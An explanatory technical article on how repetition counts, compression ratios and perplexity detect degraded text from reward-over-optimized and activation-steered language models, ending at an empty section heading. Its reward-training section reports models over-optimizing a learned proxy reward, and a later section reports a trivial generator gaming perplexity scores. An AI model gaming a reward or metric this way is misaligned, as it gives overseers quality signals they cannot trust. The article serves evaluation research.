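# How well cheap fluency and diversity metrics detect degraded language model outputs

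## How over-optimized and over-steered models fail, and what counts as detection

Cheap fluency and diversity metrics score machine-written text without a human reader. Some count repeated words, some measure how predictable a text is, and others compare many answers to the same question. A language model can break when its developers train it too hard towards a reward, or when they push its internal state too far towards some topic or trait. Researchers use these metrics to detect such failures because reading thousands of outputs is slow. Whether a metric detects a failure depends on how the text broke, and the result is more or less useful depending on what the researcher wanted to know.

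### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, and a program uses those probabilities to draw one token and append it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text.

Sampling temperature changes the probabilities from which the next token is drawn. With logits u and temperature t, token i has probability exp(u_i/t) / Σ_j exp(u_j/t). Three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at t = 1. The probability of the most likely token rises to 0.87 at t = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at t = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text more varied but riskier.

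Searching for the most probable text and sampling from the full distribution can both produce bad output, even in a model without reward training or steering. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a news item about unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. The repetition continued because, for the vast majority of phrases tested, each repetition made the next one more probable. The nonsense came from the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together likely enough to be sampled occasionally. Once sampled, an odd token becomes context for everything that follows. Reward training and steering act on these same probabilities.

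### Training on a learned reward

It is easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write a formula for a good one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their training signal on that. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the writing model to earn a high predicted reward r. The full reward for a reply y to a prompt x also had a penalty:

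R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The log ratio averaged over the model's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from π₀. If training has made a reply eight times as probable, the log ratio is about 2.1, and at β = 0.1 the reply needs 0.21 more reward to offset the penalty. Implementations often apply the penalty at each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, but add r only once, at the end. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

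The second job matters because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. As the writing model drifts, it can reach regions where the proxy is unreliable, and further training then amplifies the proxy's errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes this feedback loop. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and a model past the peak is over-optimized. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much divergence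 to allow for a given number of human comparisons.

A model can lose variety even when the reward contains no errors. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that if reward is the only goal, a model that puts all its probability on one top-scoring reply is already optimal, even when other replies score just as high. With the penalty, the best solution is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r/β). If the original model found two replies equally probable and one scores 0.5 higher, training at β = 0.5 should favour the higher-scoring reply by 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.05 the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring reply effectively disappears. Raising β keeps more variety but also holds the model closer to its less useful starting point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing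 expected reward itself. The penalty is also not guaranteed to prevent quality from falling. When Gao and colleagues varied its size, using one size of writing model and one of reward model, its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer passes on, without changing its weights. The activations carry what the model has computed about the text so far. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one from the other to get a steering vector v. During generation they added a multiple of v to the activation h, giving h + αv,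 where α is the steering strength. Later work often averages activations over many texts on each side of the contrast.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied how token probabilities change as the steering strength α grows, first in a simplified model and then in experiments on eleven language models. Most tokens become more probable, reach a peak and then decline. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier, which is why moderate steering works. A few tokens keep rising and end up with most of the probability. In a real transformer, a normalization step rescales the activations, so once αv is much larger than h, the next-token probabilities depend only on the direction of v and not on the prompt.

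Steering can make different models fail in different ways. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine small models towards emotions. Some stayed coherent, some collapsed into repetition ("contentment contentment"), and others produced incoherent text, sometimes with stray Chinese words. A small increase in strength can also be enough to break the output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a direction labelled as coffee's effects on health worked well at strength 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8, while other directions had no effect below 10. Suitable strengths also differ between papers. Turner and colleagues typically stayed below 15, whereas Jeong, who scales the vector to the size of the activations, recommends starting at 0.005.

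### Damage in one output and damage across many

The examples below make the kinds of damage concrete. Every text in them has twelve words, so length cannot explain a difference in score.

| Example | Text | Damage | Needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sentence | "We walked past the bakery at dawn and bought two warm rolls." | None | |
| Loop | "The carrot is a carrot. The carrot is a carrot. The carrot" | Repetition | The text |
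| Word salad | "rolls dawn the two at bakery walked warm we past bought and" | No word order | The text |
| False sentence | "The bakery at dawn sells two warm rolls that cure most infections." | Fluent falsehood | The text and some knowledge of the world |
| Copied set | The healthy sentence, four times, as the answer to one prompt | No variety at all | The other outputs |
| Paraphrase set | "At daybreak we went by a bakery and purchased two hot buns." / "Passing the baker as day broke, we got ourselves two warm rolls." / "Our sunrise stroll passed a bakery, which sold us two toasty rolls." / "First light found us outside a bakery, buying two steaming bread rolls." | One idea, reworded | The other outputs and their meaning |

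The looping example comes from a small real model that Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered towards the concept "carrot" in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. The model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The word salad example is the healthy sentence with its words shuffled, so a score that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart.

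Steering can also make the steered concept appear where the prompt doesn't call for it, which can't be detected from the output text alone. If the prompt was "Describe a place", the loop is off-topic as well as repetitive. But off-topic text can still be grammatical. Turner and colleagues built a vector from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, gave the model the opening "I went up to my friend and said", and got a passage about an episode of a wedding show. At strength 100, the same pair of prompts also broke the grammar ("I don't know what i n the being of it"). *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steered models often lose track of the prompt and produce only the steered behaviour.

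A false sentence is even harder to detect, because nothing is wrong with its form. Steering can produce such text directly. Turner and colleagues steered a model with a vector made from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and the model wrote, in good English, directing visitors to the Vatican to see the tower.

Each member of the copied set is the healthy sentence, so any score that takes one output at a time must give all four the same clean result. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that this holds for mode collapse in general, because the collapsed outputs really are good on the measured dimensions and the failure shows only in the distribution of outputs. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random personas, more than 10% had the first name Astrid, though the name is not a mistake in any single persona. Repetition across outputs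 counts as mode collapse only where many answers would be acceptable; a model asked for 7 × 8 should answer 56 every time.

The four sentences in the paraphrase set vary in wording (form diversity) but not in meaning (content diversity). No three-word sequence appears in more than one of them, yet they all report the same errand. To study content diversity on its own, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowdworkers write sets of responses with either varied or uniform content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases. The distinction matters in practice because *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between form-based and content-based scores.

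### What a cheap score has to do

A score is cheap if it needs no human rater and no large judge model. Human evaluation remains the gold standard for generated text, but it is slow and expensive, as Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) note in their survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation*. The usual substitute is an LLM judge; Macocco and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters grade each text 0, 1 or 2. Counting words takes almost no computation, and comparing embeddings takes only a small network. Perplexity is a borderline case because a language model has to process the text to compute it, and Macocco and colleagues used one with 13 billion parameters.

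Researchers use such scores for three purposes. One is to rank models or methods by average quality. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the standard way to test this at the system level, which is to average each model's scores and human ratings over all prompts, then correlate the two sets of averages. At the output level, it correlates scores and ratings across the models' answers to each prompt, then averages those correlations over the prompts.

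Averaging makes ranking models much easier than judging single texts. Suppose a score averages 0.90 on a healthy model's outputs and 0.85 on a damaged model's, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. Averages over 1,000 outputs from each model will practically never rank the two in the wrong order. But if the scores follow a bell curve, a random output from the healthy model will score higher than a random output from the damaged one only about 64% of the time.

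Published results show the same gap. In *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022), three automatic scores of style strength correlated with human judgement at 0.93 to 0.97 over 8 systems, but only 0.33 to 0.42 over 640 single sentences. The sentence-level figures use a different correlation formula that generally gives lower values, but that explains only part of the drop. How well a metric ranks systems can also depend on how much the systems differ. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems with small differences in automatic score, as is common in practice. The correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written reference, then fell to nearly zero.

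Another task is to follow the damage as one setting, such as α or the KL divergence, is increased. The setting already orders the outputs, so the test looks easy and objective, but a score can track the setting very well without detecting damage. The number of times "carrot" occurs, for example, will rise with α from the lowest useful value, long before the text breaks down. A good damage detector might stay flat until the collapse and then jump, and so correlate less with α than the carrot count does.

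Flagging single bad outputs is the hardest task. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a filter that discards a completion if it has fewer than five tokens, if any token occurs more than 15 times in a row, or if its perplexity exceeds e⁵, about 148. The carrot loop would pass the repetition rule however long it ran, because it repeats a phrase and never the same token twice in a row. Metrics can also wrongly flag good outputs. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) found that ROUGE gave low scores to bad answers, but often to good ones as well.

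A metric can also work on single outputs but fail to rank models. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found that every correlation between automatic scores and human ratings was statistically significant for single sentences, but most were not for whole systems. Part of the reason is the small number of systems, so this is weak evidence that the scores rank systems badly. A simpler example is a perfect loop detector, which cannot rank two models that never loop, even if one of them gives the same answer every time.

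### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and a score ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.8.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each call half of 100 texts broken and agree on 90, kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 5 broken and they still agree on 90, kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. Raw agreement can therefore make a detector look much better than it is when damage is rare. For graded scales, a linear version of kappa counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement.

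AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits the flagging task. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two bad outputs have alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the bad output scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

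Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the score ranks the same text as better as a person does. Agreement on 7 of 10 pairs gives 0.7, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

All four inherit the weaknesses of the human ratings. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. An automatic metric with a pairwise accuracy of 0.75 would do about as well there as another person. Macocco and colleagues rated the texts themselves and reached an average linear kappa of 0.82 with one another on a shared set of 30 examples. For fluency, the kappa between the human ratings and the LLM judge was 0.62. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In the formality study, they agreed most about content and least about style. Celikyilmaz and colleagues list diversity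 among the qualities that human evaluation handles poorly, even with many raters, so human ratings are weakest as a standard for detecting mode collapse.

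## Repetition and vocabulary counts within one output

The simplest fluency and diversity metrics count how often words or phrases repeat within a single output. They need no second model or human-written text for comparison, and they detect loops well. But they give longer texts worse scores, which can make a model that works normally look degraded.

### Four scores

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words. It is the most common measure of vocabulary richness, according to *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026). A text in which no word repeats scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as more words repeat.

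Distinct-n does the same for n-grams, so distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used distinct-1 and distinct-2 on dialogue models that tended to give safe, commonplace replies such as "I don't know". They divided both counts by the number of words. Later papers commonly divide by the number of n-grams instead, so a text without repetition scores 1 for any n. The healthy sentence has twelve words but only eleven word pairs, so its distinct-2 would be 0.92 under the original definition and 1.0 under the later one.

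Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, turned the score round so that high values mean repetition:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

The gzip compression ratio measures repetition by how much the file-compression program gzip shrinks a text. When gzip meets a string of characters that occurred earlier, it stores a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Papers define the ratio in opposite directions. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so a low value means repetition. The formula in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so a high value means repetition, although the sentence introducing the formula describes the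 inverse. The paper's reported values match the formula. Gzip shrinks a pool of 500 news summaries, so a value such as 2.3 for that pool must be the original size divided by the compressed size.

The four scores come out as follows on the single test texts, ignoring capitals and punctuation except for gzip.

| Text | Type-token ratio (distinct-1) | distinct-2 | seq-rep-4 | gzip, original ÷ compressed |
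|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy sentence | 12/12 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0 | below 1 |
| Loop | 4/12 = 0.33 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 4/9 = 0.44 | about 1.4 |
| Word salad | 12/12 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0 | below 1 |
| False sentence | 12/12 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0 | below 1 |

All four scores distinguish the loop from the other three texts, but none usefully separates those three from each other. Shuffling the healthy sentence destroys its word pairs, but the new pairs are all different too, and distinct-2 doesn't measure whether a pair makes sense. None of the counts depends on whether rolls cure infections. The other three gzip ratios are below 1 because every gzip file includes 18 bytes of header and checksum, which is more than compression can save on a short sentence. The loop still shrinks from 58 bytes to about 42. If it continued to 1,000 characters, gzip would need only about 50 bytes,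 for a ratio of about 20.

Real loops are just as easy to detect. Welleck and colleagues had a model continue Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The model's continuations had an average seq-rep-4 of 0.442, compared with 0.006 for the human continuations.

Word salad from a real model can get a normal repetition score, as the table suggests. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Harry Potter books using Welleck and colleagues' training method, which lowers the probability of repeated words and phrases. After four passes through the data, a sample from the model turned into gibberish about halfway through ("Patron Patron: Dumbledore Death Spellpike"). The model's seq-rep-4 was still between 0.005 and 0.011, depending on the sampling method, compared with 0.007 for the books.

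On longer texts, scrambled words do change gzip compressibility, but in the wrong direction. Hadad and colleagues found that documents of 479 randomly chosen words compressed less than human or machine writing. A researcher who treats low compressibility as a sign that text isn't degraded would therefore rank random words above human prose.

### Why longer texts score lower

Suppose another sentence follows the healthy one: "The rolls were still warm when we got to the old bridge." The text now has 24 words, 19 of them different, so its type-token ratio has dropped from 1.0 to 0.79 even though nothing is wrong with it. The second sentence repeats "rolls", "warm" and "we" because it is about the same walk, and "the" because English needs such words. The 23 word pairs are still all different, so distinct-2 stays at 1.0, though it also falls in longer texts.

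Heaps' law describes how the type-token ratio declines in large bodies of text. The number of different words V grows with the total number N as V = cN^b, where b is less than 1, so the ratio is cN^(b−1). Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, found values of b from 0.53 to 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each. At b = 0.6, ten times as much text contains about four times as many different words, so the ratio falls to about 40% of its earlier value.

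This effect can reverse a comparison. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) reports a type-token ratio of 0.15 for an excerpt of about 31,000 words from the memoir *The Education of Henry Adams* and 0.015 for a collection of 8 million words by many human writers. (Heaps' law with b = 0.6 predicts 0.016 for the second from the first, a closer match than one should expect for such different material.) A memoir generated by ChatGPT, about as long as the Adams excerpt, scored 0.074, which is half the excerpt's score but nearly five times the collection's.

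Li and colleagues divided the count of distinct n-grams by the number of words "to avoid favoring long sentences", but the resulting metric favors short ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that a model can raise its distinct-n score just by writing shorter replies, which is easy to arrange with decoding settings.

### Correcting for length

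Liu and colleagues kept the count of different words but changed what they divide it by. Their Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD) is

EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

In this formula, N is the number of different words in the text, C is the total number of words, and V is the vocabulary size, for which they suggest a common value such as 30,522. The denominator is the expected number of different words in C random draws from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely. Each draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, so all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. One minus that is the probability that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V sums this probability over the vocabulary.

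EAD's denominator grows more slowly than the text because later draws increasingly repeat earlier words. When a set of replies doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 words, the expected count rises by 52%, from about 14,700 to 22,300. Under Heaps' law with b = 0.6, the number of different words also rises by 52%, so EAD stays level while distinct-1 loses about a quarter of its value.

Real speakers don't choose words with equal probability, so the correction is only approximate. It worked on most of the dialogue datasets Liu and colleagues tried, but on Twitter data EAD still fell as texts got longer. They suspect the site's length limit makes people pack more into short messages, and advise checking how EAD varies with length on the training data before relying on it.

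They also compared both scores with human ratings of ten methods for generating dialogue. On everyday conversations, the Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for distinct-1 and 0.62 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.62 for distinct-1 and 0.65 for EAD. Two methods tied on distinct-1 for the everyday conversations, although one wrote longer replies. Both EAD and the raters scored that one higher. Ten methods is a small sample, and the gain on film subtitles is small. Raters were also told that it is harder to keep adding new words in longer sentences, and were asked to consider length when judging variety. The ratings therefore already adjusted for length, as EAD does, and they measured variety of vocabulary, not quality.

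EAD's correction barely changes the score for a single output. In a 500-word answer, the expected number of distinct words is about 496, so EAD and distinct-1 differ by less than 1%. The correction matters for pools of many thousands of words, which are used to measure variety across outputs.

For one output, fixed-length windows are simpler and work better. The moving-average type-token ratio is the average of the type-token ratios of every run of w consecutive words. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), a study of English translations of the Pali Canon, used 500-word windows to compare collections of different lengths. Chatbot answers are often shorter than that and need a smaller window.

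Cutting every text to the same length is cruder but makes any score comparable. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* used gzip to compress the pooled news summaries of each of six models. StableLM had the longest summaries and the highest compression ratio (2.72), so it looked the most repetitive. After each summary was cut to the length of the shortest one for the same article, Llama-2 had the highest ratio (2.96) and StableLM's fell to 2.39. However, adding a model with shorter outputs can mean cutting and scoring everything again.

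A third remedy, from *Diverse, not Short* (2025), keeps each text whole. It sorts a large number of responses by length, divides the diversity scores at each length into ten equal groups, and gives a new response the number of the group its score falls into. This works with any diversity score but needs enough earlier responses at every length.

### Cases that mislead the counts

Good writing sometimes repeats itself. A shop's opening hours might read "Monday closed, Tuesday 9 to 5, Wednesday 9 to 5, Thursday 9 to 5, Friday 9 to 5". The type-token ratio is 0.5, not far above the loop's 0.33. But no four-word run occurs twice, because each includes the name of a day, so seq-rep-4 is 0. Even longer n-grams can repeat in good writing. Computer code repeats whole lines for good reason, and songs have refrains. Samuel Beckett's prose piece *Lessness* introduces no new word in its second half,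 and in Massaro's count 58% of its four-word runs repeat earlier ones. The figure for the ChatGPT memoir was only 24%, so any fixed limit low enough to flag the memoir would also flag *Lessness*.

The choice of n affects how well a score separates texts. The two memoirs' type-token ratios differ by a factor of two, but their shares of repeated four-word runs differ by a factor of more than twenty (1% for Adams and 24% for ChatGPT), because all writers reuse common words but few reuse whole phrases. The score stops working if n is too large for the text. The carrot loop gets a perfect distinct-n of 1.0 at n = 8 because its twelve words contain only five eight-word runs, each starting at a different point in the cycle.

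Small variations between repetitions also lower the score. In Welleck and colleagues' experiments, one continuation repeated that a basketball player had been named to the same kind of team, with a new date each time. Its seq-rep-4 was 0.277, while a passage repeating "We're going to crash" scored 0.787.

Loops that repeat a long passage are harder to detect early. If a model repeats a p-word passage with no internal repetition until the text is L words long, seq-rep-n is 1 − p/(L − n + 1). For a 60-word paragraph, seq-rep-4 is 0.38 after 100 words and 0.80 after 300. For a 90-word paragraph, it is only 0.07 after 100 words. Moving windows can miss such loops completely, since a 50-word window never contains the same part of a 60-word paragraph twice.

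A loop that begins late in a text has little effect on a repetition score averaged over the whole text. If the first 450 words of a 500-word answer never repeat a four-word run and the last 50 repeat the same five words in a loop, seq-rep-4 is 0.08 for the whole answer but 0.89 for the last 50 words. Cutting texts to a common length can remove the loop altogether. Reporting the score of each text's most repetitive window alongside the average would expose a late loop. Hadad and colleagues instead recomputed the gzip ratio after each added sentence. In their comparison of matched human and machine texts, the ratio levelled off for the human texts, while the machine texts became increasingly compressible after about 20 sentences.

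Finally, every count depends on what the program treats as a word. If it splits only at spaces, "carrot" and "carrot." become different words, and the loop's type-token ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.42. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues removed punctuation and capitals, yet their Turkish tweets had a ratio more than four times that of an equally large set of English ones. Turkish builds long words by adding endings, so one stem appears in many forms. A single cut-off would therefore be far too lenient for Turkish or far too strict for English.

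## Perplexity as a fluency score

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It penalizes word salad, which gets a perfect score from repetition counts, because shuffled words are hard to predict. But loops are very predictable, so they get low perplexity, which researchers usually take as a sign of fluency.

### One formula, three uses

For a text of m tokens x₁ … x_m,

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ_i log p(x_i | x₁ … x_(i−1)))

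Here p is the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If every token in the healthy sentence has probability 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is 10, the same as for a uniform choice among ten tokens at each step. Researchers use the formula for three purposes that are easy to confuse.

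*A model's perplexity on human text* measures how well the model predicts human writing. When models are compared on the same text, split into the same tokens, a lower value means better prediction. The calculation uses none of the model's own writing, so it provides no direct evidence of degraded output.

*An outside model's perplexity on generated text* is the usual fluency score. Now the scoring model stays the same and the text changes, which alters what a low value means. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the score into two parts:

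log perplexity = entropy of the generator's outputs + KL divergence of the generator from the scoring model

Both terms are per token. Entropy measures how varied the outputs are, so a generator can improve its score just by becoming less varied. A generator that always outputs the scoring model's most probable text gets the best possible score.

Small losses of variety also lower perplexity. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.3, perplexity falls by 26%. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) compared three diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Modest changes in sampling temperature reversed the models' ranking, although none of the settings produced obviously damaged text. They recommend varying the temperature and comparing models at equal entropy.

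*The unmodified model's perplexity on steered output* depends on the entropy of that output as well as on how far steering has moved the model. Suppose the unmodified model's own outputs have an entropy of 2.3 per token, and so a perplexity of 10. If steering adds a divergence of 2.0 but cuts the entropy to 0.3, the perplexity is still 10. The same can happen when researchers score an over-optimized model's outputs with the model from before reward training. Perplexity can also rise without any damage. A model steered towards weddings may write perfect English that the unmodified model would rarely have produced for that prompt.

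### Why loops score well

The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for the test texts, treating each word as one token.

| Text | Assumed token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy sentence | 0.1 throughout | 10 |
| Loop | 0.1 for the first five, 0.9 for the next seven | 2.8 |
| Loop, continued to 100 words | 0.1 for the first five, 0.9 for the rest | 1.2 |
| Word salad | 0.001 throughout | 1,000 |
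| False sentence | 0.001 for "cure", 0.1 for the rest | 15 |

The loop scores better than the healthy sentence, and its perplexity approaches 1.1 as it gets longer. High values are also ambiguous. "Cure" raises the false sentence's perplexity because it is unexpected after "rolls that", but an original phrase would also raise it. The copied set averages 10, the same as the healthy sentence it repeats.

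Holtzman and colleagues measured this pattern in 2019 by having GPT-2 score its own continuations of web pages. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Search for the most probable text | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
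| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set threshold, here 95%. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human text rather than as low as possible. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing regularly includes less predictable words.

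Newer models show the same effect. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that the token probabilities of reasoning models look fairly normal when a loop begins but rise as it continues. Researchers disagree about the cause. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on copying circuits that form inside the network. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) adds that models, especially smaller ones, may fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what to write next.

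A stronger scoring model doesn't necessarily help. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from weaker models whose activations the researchers had altered, and the resulting perplexity scores did not match the coherence ratings.

Repetition lowers the perplexity of good text as well. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, repeated the last ten tokens of each of 2,786 Wikipedia passages twelve times. The average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 4.84. The added length explains some of the drop, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity. But repeating only the final token twelve times, which adds little length, still lowered the average to 35.

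### Testing the score with deliberate damage

Such experiments test a metric without collecting human ratings. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general method in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They start with clean text, add one kind of damage that any reader would notice, and compare the average scores before and after. A metric fails if the damaged text scores at least as well as the clean text. When they increase the damage in steps, the score should worsen each time.

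Correlation studies can test a metric only on the kinds of damage that occur in their samples. Artificial errors avoid this limitation, but as He and colleagues acknowledge, they may not resemble the errors real models make.

One test in the paper compared clean Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens with text of the same length made by randomly stringing together Wikipedia's most frequent four-word runs, such as "in the middle of". GPT-2 gave the strung-together text lower perplexity than the real paragraphs. The last column shows the paper's repetition score, which is the same as seq-rep-4.

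| Text | Perplexity | Repetition of four-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real paragraphs | 25.6 | 0.02 |
| Random strings of the 10 most frequent runs | 4.5 | 0.54 |
| Random strings of the 50 most frequent runs | 11.6 | 0.20 |
| Random strings of the 100 most frequent runs | 18.2 | 0.12 |

The start of each run is hard to predict, but the last word is easy, and these easy words lower the average. The text only has to make sense for up to four words at a time. However, strings built from the 100 most frequent three-word runs scored slightly worse than real text, at 27.4, so the result depends on how long and how common the runs are.

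In another test, He and colleagues repeated the last four tokens of each paragraph at its end. Perplexity fell from 21.8 to 15.5 with ten copies, 10.7 with twenty and 8.1 with thirty. They also tried a version of perplexity based on RoBERTa, a model that predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. This version also gave better scores to repetitive text, and it failed the frequent-run test with the top 10 and top 50 runs, but not with the top 100.

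The choice of scoring model can also bias a comparison. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 small, medium and large on Wikipedia text and had each continue Wikipedia passages. They scored the continuations with the original GPT-2 models and with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family.

| Scoring model | Text by small GPT-2 | Text by medium GPT-2 | Text by large GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
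| Medium GPT-2 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 19.1 |
| Large GPT-2 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| OPT-2.7b | 24.2 | 19.1 | 17.2 |

Each GPT-2 model gave the lowest perplexity to text from its own further-trained version. OPT-2.7b ranked the large model's text first, as expected if larger models write better. He et al. saw a similar bias across families when they scored news summaries by their probability. The four BART and T5 models each gave the best score to the summarizer built on the same model, and three of them ranked another summarizer from the same family second. Scoring steered text with the unmodified model is therefore especially risky when the comparison includes models from other families.

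One of Franca and Tong's generators requires no training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text, and scored better than eleven of the twelve trained generators.

The list also passed a check that many researchers report alongside perplexity, the entropy of the word frequencies within each text, which is meant to show whether a model is reusing a few words. The list scored higher on this than real text (5.93 against 5.48), although the generator writes the same list every time. A repetition count would have caught it, since the list has a seq-rep-4 of 0.61 in a text of 1,024 tokens. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity, word entropy and four-word repetition, and warns that the three must be read together.

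A steered model is unlikely to write such a list by accident. These strings matter more if someone trains a model to lower its perplexity, because they show how far the score can improve without the text making sense.

Wang and colleagues found that perplexity also depends on text length and punctuation. Undamaged sentences shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, so the healthy sentence would probably score well above 10 in practice. A sentence about Nero's rulings scored 77 and one about his popularity scored 188, but together they scored 61. Scores became fairly stable above about 100 tokens. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

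Extreme values can also distort an average. Wang and colleagues' passages had a mean perplexity of 412 and a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few texts had a very large influence on the mean. If two texts of equal length score 10 and 1,000, their mean perplexity is 505, but averaging the log probabilities first gives 100. Studies should state how they averaged the scores, or report the median.

### A proof about confident mistakes

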